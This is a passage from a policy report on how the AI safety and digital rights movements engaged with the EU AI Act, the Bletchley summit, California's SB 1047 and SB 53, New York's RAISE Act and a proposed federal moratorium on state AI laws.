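| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

A paper can count as disengaged without being hostile to the other field. A paper about making image classifiers robust has no particular reason to discuss injustice, and most pairs of academic specialties would probably score high on this measure. Many of the disengaged papers cite the other field in passing. About a quarter of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers mention the other field at least once.

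The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

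Even so, the table suggests that the public quarrel was unrepresentative. Fewer than 1% of the papers attacked the other field's position. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so, but the usual attitude in both fields was indifference.

### Proposals to bring the fields together

Roytburg and Miller want tests that a model can pass only if it both resists misuse and treats groups of people fairly. They also suggest conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose research on cases where one field's safeguards can undermine the other's. For example, methods that stop a model from producing abusive language can also make it treat text about marginalised groups unfairly.

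Safety researchers study open weights mainly as a source of misuse, while ethicists ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want technical research that considers both, a proposal that bears directly on digital rights. Such research could establish how much publishing a model helps attackers and how much keeping it closed strengthens its owner. People would still have to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other.

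Müller and Spielkamp doubt that real dialogue is possible while longtermists give extinction overwhelming weight. That may rule out a shared philosophy, but a joint campaign requires much less agreement. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI, published *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint letter proposing three American policies against both present harms and future threats. Since *Bernstein*, EFF has resisted requirements for official permission to publish software, so a policy that unites safety and ethics campaigners can still divide them from the digital rights movement.

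## Europe: the AI Act and the Bletchley summit, 2021 to 2026

In Brussels, both movements lobbied over the same law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, which sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk (Baccini, 2023, *22 hours not enough*). The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as government "social scoring" of citizens, and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. It proposed lighter rules for chatbots and none for spam filters. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text.

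### What the two sides asked for

EDRi coordinated the digital rights campaign. According to Computer Weekly, 114 organisations supported its November 2021 statement, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. The coalition wanted to ban face recognition in public places, whether police ran it live or on stored video. It also wanted to ban predictive policing, software that claims to read emotions, and software that infers people's race, religion or politics from their faces or bodies. It opposed special exemptions for police and migration authorities, and wanted anyone using high-risk AI to first assess its effect on people's rights.

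The Future of Life Institute focused on the lack of rules in the Commission's proposal for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as GPT-3 that people can adapt to many tasks. It published its first position paper in August 2021. A student's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, lists the institute's main requests as covering AI's full and future risks, strengthening fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. By July 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023) was making detailed recommendations on duties for general-purpose models, outside assessments and a central AI Office.

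### A letter that both sides signed

On October 25, 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, ten organisations asked members of the European Parliament to put legal duties on the developers of general-purpose AI. Open Future's *Call for better protections of people affected* (2022) lists EDRi, Access Now, Bits of Freedom, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Polish group Panoptykon among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, also signed.

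The signatories wanted the developer to manage risks, document the model and test its accuracy, while operators would handle human oversight and anything specific to their own use. Several hundred applications may run on one model. They argued that if the law made each operator responsible for testing it, several hundred firms would have to check something they could not properly inspect or change, and a fault in the model would still reach all of their products.

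Both movements could sign this letter without changing their views about what makes AI dangerous. It lists harms such as extremist propaganda, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data, and does not mention extinction. But someone who feared losing control of advanced AI would also want its developers to test it. Besides signing, the institute contributed to the letter's definition of general-purpose AI, which cites a paper co-written by Risto Uuk, now the institute's head of European policy.

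The signatories wanted the duties to apply however a developer made its model available, and their examples included BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, whose developers had published the weights. European digital rights groups were thus willing to regulate the developers of open models, which counts against the idea that conflicting policy tools always kept the movements apart. However, they were not asked to support a ban on publishing weights, which would have been a harder test.

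AI ethics researchers wanted similar rules. In the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, Timnit Gebru and staff from the institute and Mozilla argued that the law must cover general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and institutions joined them.

### The December 2023 negotiations

Parliament took up much of what both sides wanted, but many governments resisted. At a meeting in November 2023, France and Germany asked negotiators to withdraw the planned rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. They feared the rules would hurt European start-ups such as France's Mistral. Parliament's representatives walked out of the meeting, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes heavy lobbying by large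 technology companies against these rules.

The dispute over police powers was older. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from the Council's closed meetings. In November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". In October 2023, Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing as an important tool for law enforcement.

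The final round began on the afternoon of December 6, 2023, with a 22-hour session in which negotiators reached a provisional agreement on foundation models. An official told Maggiore and colleagues that discussion of the prohibitions began only at six in the morning, when everyone was exhausted.

During the talks, the Council presented a text headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which Henning published in *The Member States' Wish List*. Governments wanted police to be able to sort people by religion or political opinion when this was directly relevant to a specific crime or threat, and to use live face recognition to find suspects in 19 categories of crime. Parliament's negotiators answered with a list of further prohibitions, and the two sides reached a deal on December 8.

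The final Act lists 16 categories of crime instead of 19, leaving out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. Parliament had less success with stored video. In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, La Quadrature du Net complains that later "technical" discussions gutted a restriction that had survived the December talks.

In AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the digital rights coalition compared the final text with its demands. The first six rows below rely mainly on that comparison and on EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023).

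| Demand | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban live face recognition in public | Digital rights coalition | Police may still use it to find certain victims and suspects or prevent terrorist attacks |
| Ban face recognition on stored video | Digital rights coalition | No ban, and safeguards that the coalition thought police could easily avoid |
| Ban predictive policing | Digital rights coalition | The ban covers some predictions based on personality or profiling, but not most systems |
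| Ban emotion recognition | Digital rights coalition | The ban covers workplaces and education, but not police or border authorities |
| No special treatment for security agencies | Digital rights coalition | The Act does not apply to national security, and police and migration authorities register their systems out of public view |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | Digital rights coalition | Public bodies and some companies must do so, but need not consult the people affected |
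| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Both | Developers must document their models, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them and reduce the dangers |
| Outside assessment of general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute | The Act does not generally require it before release |
| A central AI Office | Future of Life Institute | The Commission set one up |

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The signatories of the October 2022 letter had asked for more. They wanted all developers of general-purpose AI to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems. Even so, the existential risk community got most of the structure it wanted, while the digital rights coalition lost on many of its central demands. When a commissioner called the rule on live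 face recognition a full ban with three exceptions, Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* replied that "a ban with three exceptions is anything but a full ban".

The exemptions may matter less than the coalition feared. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions and other laws still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that these protections usually apply only after a violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain.

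### Whether negotiators traded police powers for model rules

Parliament secured rules for foundation models and then gave way on much of the police chapter. Some circumstantial evidence suggests that it may have traded one for the other. In November, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that foundation models, police use and enforcement were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to resolve them in parallel, as IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports. France wanted concessions on both models and police powers, and after giving way on models, it had a reason to expect something on police powers.

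But negotiators normally link issues when no part of a deal is final until all of it is agreed. If Parliament had already traded the bans for the model rules, its negotiators would have had little reason to keep fighting for the bans. France's position on security also predated both ChatGPT and the dispute over foundation models. Maggiore and colleagues describe many governments demanding police exemptions for their own sake, and do not report any such trade.

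Time pressure is at least as good an explanation. Spain's Council presidency was about to end, European elections were due in June 2024, and failure to reach a deal could have delayed the law by a year or more. Parliament's lead negotiators were also divided, with Tudorache apparently supporting the Council's text on police powers for a time while Brando Benifei opposed it. The evidence for a trade is therefore thin. If there was one, the negotiators made it, and nothing suggests that the Future of Life Institute asked them to.

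### The Bletchley Park letter

On November 1 and 2, 2023, while the AI Act was still in doubt, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risks from AI, but that the summit should address them because the consequences would be so serious. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

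More than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter on October 30. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, names its coordinators as Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over technology; the Trades Union Congress; and Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Access Now, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, and the main American and European trade union federations.

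The signatories made a form of the distraction argument, calling the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks when employers were already firing people by algorithm and police were using biometric surveillance. They also objected to the guest list. In their view, the companies that built the most advanced systems were helping to write the rules at a closed event, while the workers and communities most affected had hardly any say.

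The official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), partly supports the letter's criticism. Its 46 entries under academia and civil society include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy. The list includes no trade unions, and Open Rights Group, Amnesty, Access Now and EDRi are also absent. But the government did invite some critics. AI Now and Mozilla, which had signed the letter, attended, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. The letter's description of civil society involvement as "selective and limited" is fair, but the summit was not restricted to people worried about extinction.

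Some of those attendees then published a joint statement. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and stop companies from evaluating themselves. The signatories included the Center for Democracy and Technology, AI Now and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute did not sign, although it also wanted independent testing.

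This was at least the second time in just over a year that groups from the two movements had signed a common text. Both texts called for binding duties on AI developers without requiring signatories to take a position on extinction risk.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups.

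The code treats the two movements' concerns differently. A developer of a model with systemic risk that signs the safety chapter must always assess four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which of them its model poses. It cannot leave out the four on the list. The first draft, from November 2024, had put large-scale discrimination on the main list. A developer that finds no systemic risk of discrimination can now spend much less effort on it than on loss of control.

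This arrangement can be defended on the grounds that discrimination often depends on how an employer or a public agency uses a model, and the Act's high-risk rules cover many of those uses, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any application. The EU delayed the high-risk rules in 2026, which weakens this defence.

### Delaying the high-risk rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which it said would save €5 billion by 2029. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package's changes to the AI Act, the GDPR (Europe's main privacy law) and the rules on website cookies. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that digital rights groups thought the loosening of the rules went too far, while industry found it too slow.

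Negotiators agreed on the AI part in May 2026, and Parliament approved it in June. DW reported that the rules for high-risk uses, including biometrics, law enforcement and border management, will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Those rules include the fundamental rights assessments that EDRi's coalition had won, so the assessments will be delayed by 16 months. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the deal did not change them, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The deal also strengthened the AI Office's powers over some systems built on those models.

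The deal also included some good news for digital rights groups. It banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. The Council rejected Parliament's proposal to exempt AI in many products that other EU laws already regulate, such as toys and medical devices. Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* notes that civil society groups had raised the same concerns as the Council, and that the final exemption covers only machinery. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. Her *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that Brussels merely gave itself more time.

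### Whether the separation cost either side anything

The rules on AI models are the clearest case in which the lack of a coalition did no harm. Digital rights groups supported them, and EDRi and several of its members had asked for duties on developers before most legislators had heard of ChatGPT. Their support may have helped show Parliament that people worried about extinction were not the only ones who wanted the rules. ChatGPT's success probably mattered more, because it made general-purpose AI hard to ignore.

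The Future of Life Institute was a less active ally on police surveillance. Its 2021 paper supported fundamental rights, but its requests for the final negotiations were mostly about general-purpose AI and enforcement. More effort from the institute probably would not have changed the result. The digital rights coalition had more than 100 organisations and strong support in Parliament, but it lost to governments that wanted these powers for their police, and the institute had no special influence over interior ministries.

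The lack of a coalition is more likely to have done harm in the case of the code of practice. Its drafters were choosing a short list of risks, and they respected safety researchers' expertise. If those researchers had insisted on keeping discrimination on the list, the drafters might have listened. But developers also wanted a shorter list, and the drafters may simply have thought that discrimination belonged under the high-risk rules. It is plausible that a coalition would have changed the list, but the case for this is speculative.

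The institute also kept to its own subject as the EU loosened the Act. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, April 2026) advised the Commission on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Bits of Freedom signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* in defence of the AI Act, but the institute did not. Its signature would probably have made little difference to the delay. The Trump administration and large technology companies were pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules (The Brussels Times, *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*), and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were behind schedule.

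## State bills on frontier AI: California and New York, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, two months after the deal on the AI Act, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill was meant to prevent frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, from causing a catastrophe.

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that they proposed it and help the legislator get it passed. SB 1047 had three sponsors, none of which was a digital rights group. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Another was Encode Justice, the youth group that had written a joint letter on AI licensing with the Future of Life Institute. The third, Economic Security California Action, was mainly worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power that smaller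 companies needed.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. In June 2024 that was roughly ten times as much computing power as developers had used for any existing model. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as:

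- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that commits what would be a crime if a person did it, with little human oversight.

The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue if a violation caused injury, damage, or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

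Besides regulating developers, the bill would require cloud companies to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The state would also plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academic researchers and start-ups.

### EFF's letter, clause by clause

On March 26, 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) wrote to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, giving its position as "support if amended". The amendment it wanted would have refocused the bill on CalCompute and removed nearly everything the Center for AI Safety cared about, so the letter was closer to opposition than its stated position suggests.

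EFF's first complaint was that the bill's definitions were vague. The bill required developers to report safety incidents, including a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, but didn't define "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". Legislators later deleted both phrases, and the final text counts only events that demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. EFF also objected that the list of dangerous capabilities ended with other threats of "comparable severity", a phrase that stayed in the final text. EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, and by what measure.

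EFF feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a version of the bill that gave some grounds for this fear. That version covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, so it might eventually have covered much cheaper models as training methods improved. By June the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and large modifications of those models.

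The criminal penalties came from requiring developers to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury. A developer could avoid many of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability. The developer could do this before training the model. EFF called the criminal penalty a harsh one for "failing to predict the future correctly". It noted that the bill gave developers 30 days to report honest errors, but thought problems might take longer to appear.

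The objection was fair, but EFF overstated the danger. Perjury requires knowingly asserting something false, so a developer whose honest prediction turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. The threat could still have frightened cautious people. Legislators dropped this form of self-certification from the bill in June. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces successive versions of the bill, shows that they removed the remaining perjury clause in August. Developers would instead have sent the attorney general an ordinary statement of compliance.

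EFF also argued that developers cannot control what people do with a released model. It borrowed an example from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The malicious part of a phishing email is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. The example shows why safety can depend on how people use a model, but it applies poorly to SB 1047, which was about mass casualties and damage of $500 million. When a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, the danger may be evident from its answers.

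The customer records raised the clearest privacy issue. The bill would have required a cloud company to record a customer's identity, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP address and time of each login. The company would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them on request to the attorney general or a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. EFF objected that the bill did not make clear how officials could demand the records or a model's shutdown. It feared "troublesome government control" over models with lawful uses.

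Legislators met this objection only in part. They removed the Frontier Model Division, but the attorney general could still ask for the records, and the section on customer records did not require a court order. A new paragraph allowed cloud companies to limit the personal information they collected, for example by accepting a corporate customer's business contact details in place of an employee's name. The shutdown clause became broader. An earlier version required cloud companies to be able to shut down a customer's computing "in the event of an emergency", and the final text dropped that limit.

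These rules would have affected hardly any private individuals, unlike the federal customer-identification proposal of January 2024. Even so, requiring a court order would have answered EFF's strongest objection without making it much harder to investigate a dangerous training run.

EFF's broadest objection was that a focus on catastrophe "pulls attention away" from harms that AI already causes. Only an amendment that changed the subject of the bill could have met this objection. The legislature's other work that year counts against it. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that dozens of AI bills were moving through the legislature, including one to require impact assessments for software that makes important decisions about people. Another, which became law, makes developers publish information about their training data. Legislators did not ignore present harms, though they may have given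 SB 1047 time they would otherwise have spent on those bills.

### A shared concern about CalCompute

In separate letters to the same committee, EFF and the Future of Life Institute gave similar advice about CalCompute. EFF wanted the state to fund the cluster fully so that it would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with. The institute, which supported the bill, warned that private donations to CalCompute would probably come from large technology companies and could give them influence over the state.

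EFF also shared some positions with the bill's business opponents. Two weeks earlier, the Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, had praised CalCompute, warned that the bill would entrench the largest companies, and objected that it regulated developers instead of users. But the association dismissed the dangers as "imagined threats of machines run amok". EFF accepted that AI models might be powerful enough to cause harm and wrote that assessing their risks "is good practice and should be standard", which was a possible basis for agreement with the bill's sponsors.

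### Counting supporters and opponents

California's legislative committees publish bill analyses listing the organisations that have registered a position. The table counts the entries in two analyses of SB 1047 and one of its successor, SB 53. The June 2024 figures come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from the same committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

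| Bill and date of hearing | Support | Support if amended | Oppose unless amended | Oppose | Digital rights groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 9 | None |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | 39 | 2 | 2 | 19 | Two, both "support if amended" |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 56 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Four, all in support |

The two digital rights groups listed in June 2024 were EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. They were the only organisations in the "support if amended" category. Most of the 39 supporters were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research, or small technology companies and investors, but they also included the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The opponents were nearly all business associations, some with little obvious connection to AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher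 Barricade Association. No digital rights group registered as an opponent, and neither the ACLU nor EPIC appears on any of the three lists.

The lists are incomplete. The Future of Life Institute appears among the supporters in April but not in June, probably because it had not sent a new letter. Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group that also works on privacy, is on neither list, although it described SB 1047 favourably and compared it to safety rules that Facebook should have faced 20 years earlier.

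The June list also shows that EFF had not changed its position by then, but not what EFF thought of the August amendments, which removed the perjury clause.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Business groups campaigned against SB 1047 from the start. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, called the bill's requirements infeasible and wanted the federal government to handle the subject. OpenAI, Google and Meta also objected, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic was more favourable, writing after the August amendments that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

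Newsom gave several reasons for the veto. According to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, he thought the bill could create a false sense of security by overlooking smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) adds that he wanted any framework to rest on empirical evidence. His veto message also criticized the bill for ignoring whether people used an AI system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

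The last reason is close to EFF's approach of regulating uses. The complaint about adaptability is less convincing, because the bill required a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027. However, the agency could not change the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model costing less than that would not have been covered until the legislature changed the law.

### SB 53

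Newsom asked a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to propose rules for frontier models. While they worked, Wiener introduced SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described it that April as a bill to plan CalCompute and protect whistleblowers at AI companies, so the bill was fairly close to what EFF had asked for a year earlier.

In June 2025, the experts recommended that companies disclose more about how they manage risks, and Wiener then added rules based on their report. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but the state does not decide how safe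 a model has to be.

Wiener narrowed the bill further to meet companies' objections. He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. He also raised the annual revenue threshold for large companies from $100 million to $500 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

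The coalition had also changed. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 too, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The new supporters included the state labour federation, Common Sense Media and several groups for parents and young people. The number of organisations opposed to the bill, or opposed unless it was amended, fell from 21 to 9.

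Oakland Privacy moved from conditional to full support. The Center for Digital Democracy, the Public Interest Privacy Center and Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy also supported the bill. That makes four digital rights groups, or three if Rotenberg's group is counted as an AI ethics organisation. The Senate's own list, which staff had verified two days earlier, includes only two of the four, Oakland Privacy and Rotenberg's group. Neither list shows EFF supporting or opposing the bill.

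SB 53 had no perjury clause and did not require cloud companies to keep customer records, so these positions help test whether conflicting policy tools kept the movements apart. Oakland Privacy dropped its conditions, as that explanation predicts. EFF neither opposed nor supported SB 53, which suggests that removing the clauses was not enough to win its support. A more likely reason it did not support the bill is its argument about attention, which applied to SB 53 as much as to SB 1047, though EFF may have had other bills to work on.

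### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the act as requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and setting fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones.

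Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments reduced the fines and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The amended act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

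| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Those with annual revenue over $500 million | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main safety rule | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
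| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Cloud customer records | Kept for seven years | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Unlike California, New York does not publish lists of registered supporters and opponents, so there is no equivalent count for the RAISE Act. EFF's main privacy objection to SB 1047 does not apply to either later law, because neither makes cloud companies collect information about their customers.

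The secrecy in SB 53 would give a digital rights group better grounds to object. The law exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and companies' assessments of the models they use internally from California's public records law. The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents and whistleblower reports. Some details should be withheld, such as a flaw that hackers could exploit, but the exemption covers whole reports. EFF has long experience of suing for government records, and could have argued for a rule that let officials remove the dangerous details and publish the rest.

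### Whether digital rights support would have changed the veto

Two digital rights groups offered conditional support for California's SB 1047, and the ACLU and EPIC were not listed as supporters. The bill's sponsors therefore lacked the full support of any major digital rights group. This meets the first condition for concluding that the separation between the two communities weakened the bill's coalition.

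It is much harder to show that this affected the result. The bill had 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where 41 are enough to pass, so the outcome depended on whether Newsom signed it. Overriding his veto would have required two-thirds of each house. The sponsors had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

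EFF probably could not have persuaded Newsom to sign the bill. It had credibility on sensitive data and automated decisions, which he mentioned in his veto message, but it partly agreed with him on these points, so its honest advice would have been to write a different bill. His other stated reasons were about small models and adaptability, and a privacy group had no special authority on either.

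Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 also suggests that his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were not the whole explanation. SB 53 covers only models above the same computing threshold, puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue, and applies regardless of whether people use a model for sensitive decisions. CalChamber and two technology associations pointed out that it would miss dangerous models from small companies, which had been one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. The biggest differences were that SB 53 required much less of companies, followed the advice of Newsom's experts, and faced less opposition from industry.

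There is some reason to think EFF's support would have helped. Junk found that varied coalitions do better on heavily lobbied issues, and SB 53, which Newsom signed, had a broader coalition. But SB 53 was also a weak bill, and weak bills attract allies and face less opposition, so his signature is not clear evidence that the coalition mattered. Digital rights support probably would not have prevented the veto. The companies' opposition and Newsom's wish to avoid burdening the industry explain it well enough.

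A stronger argument is that the separation made SB 1047 a worse bill. The perjury clause stayed in the text until August, and in June the business coalition was still warning of "potential criminal liability". A civil liberties lawyer who had helped with the first draft would probably have objected to that clause and asked that officials be required to get a court order before seeing customer records. The sponsors could have accepted both changes without giving up the safety protocol, the audits or the ban on dangerous releases. They had money to hire such a lawyer, though, so the problem was that they didn't seek the advice early enough.

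EFF may have suffered a smaller loss over CalCompute, the part of the bill it liked best. SB 53 calls for a plan for the cluster only if the legislature provides the money, and the state estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million. EFF and the Future of Life Institute had both asked for public funding in 2024. They could have campaigned for it together without either changing its view on extinction.

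## Federal preemption and age checks for chatbots, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, while California and New York were working on their frontier AI laws, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. This was an attempt at federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Both movements opposed the moratorium. They agreed less about bills to protect children from chatbots, because some of those bills would have made people prove their age.

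### The ten-year moratorium

The text the House passed on May 22 would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, thought the last phrase could cover any computerised system. It warned that Colorado, Washington and Virginia might be unable to enforce their testing or accuracy rules for face recognition. The moratorium would also have blocked California's frontier AI law, SB 53, then still a bill.

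EFF supported some state AI bills and opposed others, but it wanted states to keep the power to pass them. It argued that Congress reacts slowly and that nobody could predict what AI would look like in ten years, given how much it had changed in three. People who expected superintelligence within a decade had even more reason to make this argument.

The two movements campaigned partly together and partly separately. On May 21, Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, announced a letter from 77 organisations that it had led with Encode and two other groups. By late June that coalition had more than 140 members, according to Encode AI (2025). The Leadership Conference's separate letter, which Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported on June 12, had more than 50 signatories. They included EFF, the ACLU and EPIC, but no AI safety group.

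Groups from both sides signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) on June 25. The more than 100 signatories included EPIC, Access Now, Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that lobbies for AI safety rules. They expected to disagree about other parts of the spending bill but wrote that on preemption "we are united". They warned about biased medical decisions, rent-setting software and AI that helps people make biological weapons, but did not mention extinction.

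### Why the Senate removed it

The Senate could pass the spending bill with a simple majority, under a procedure that excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of a $42 billion broadband programme, not just its share of the $500 million in new money.

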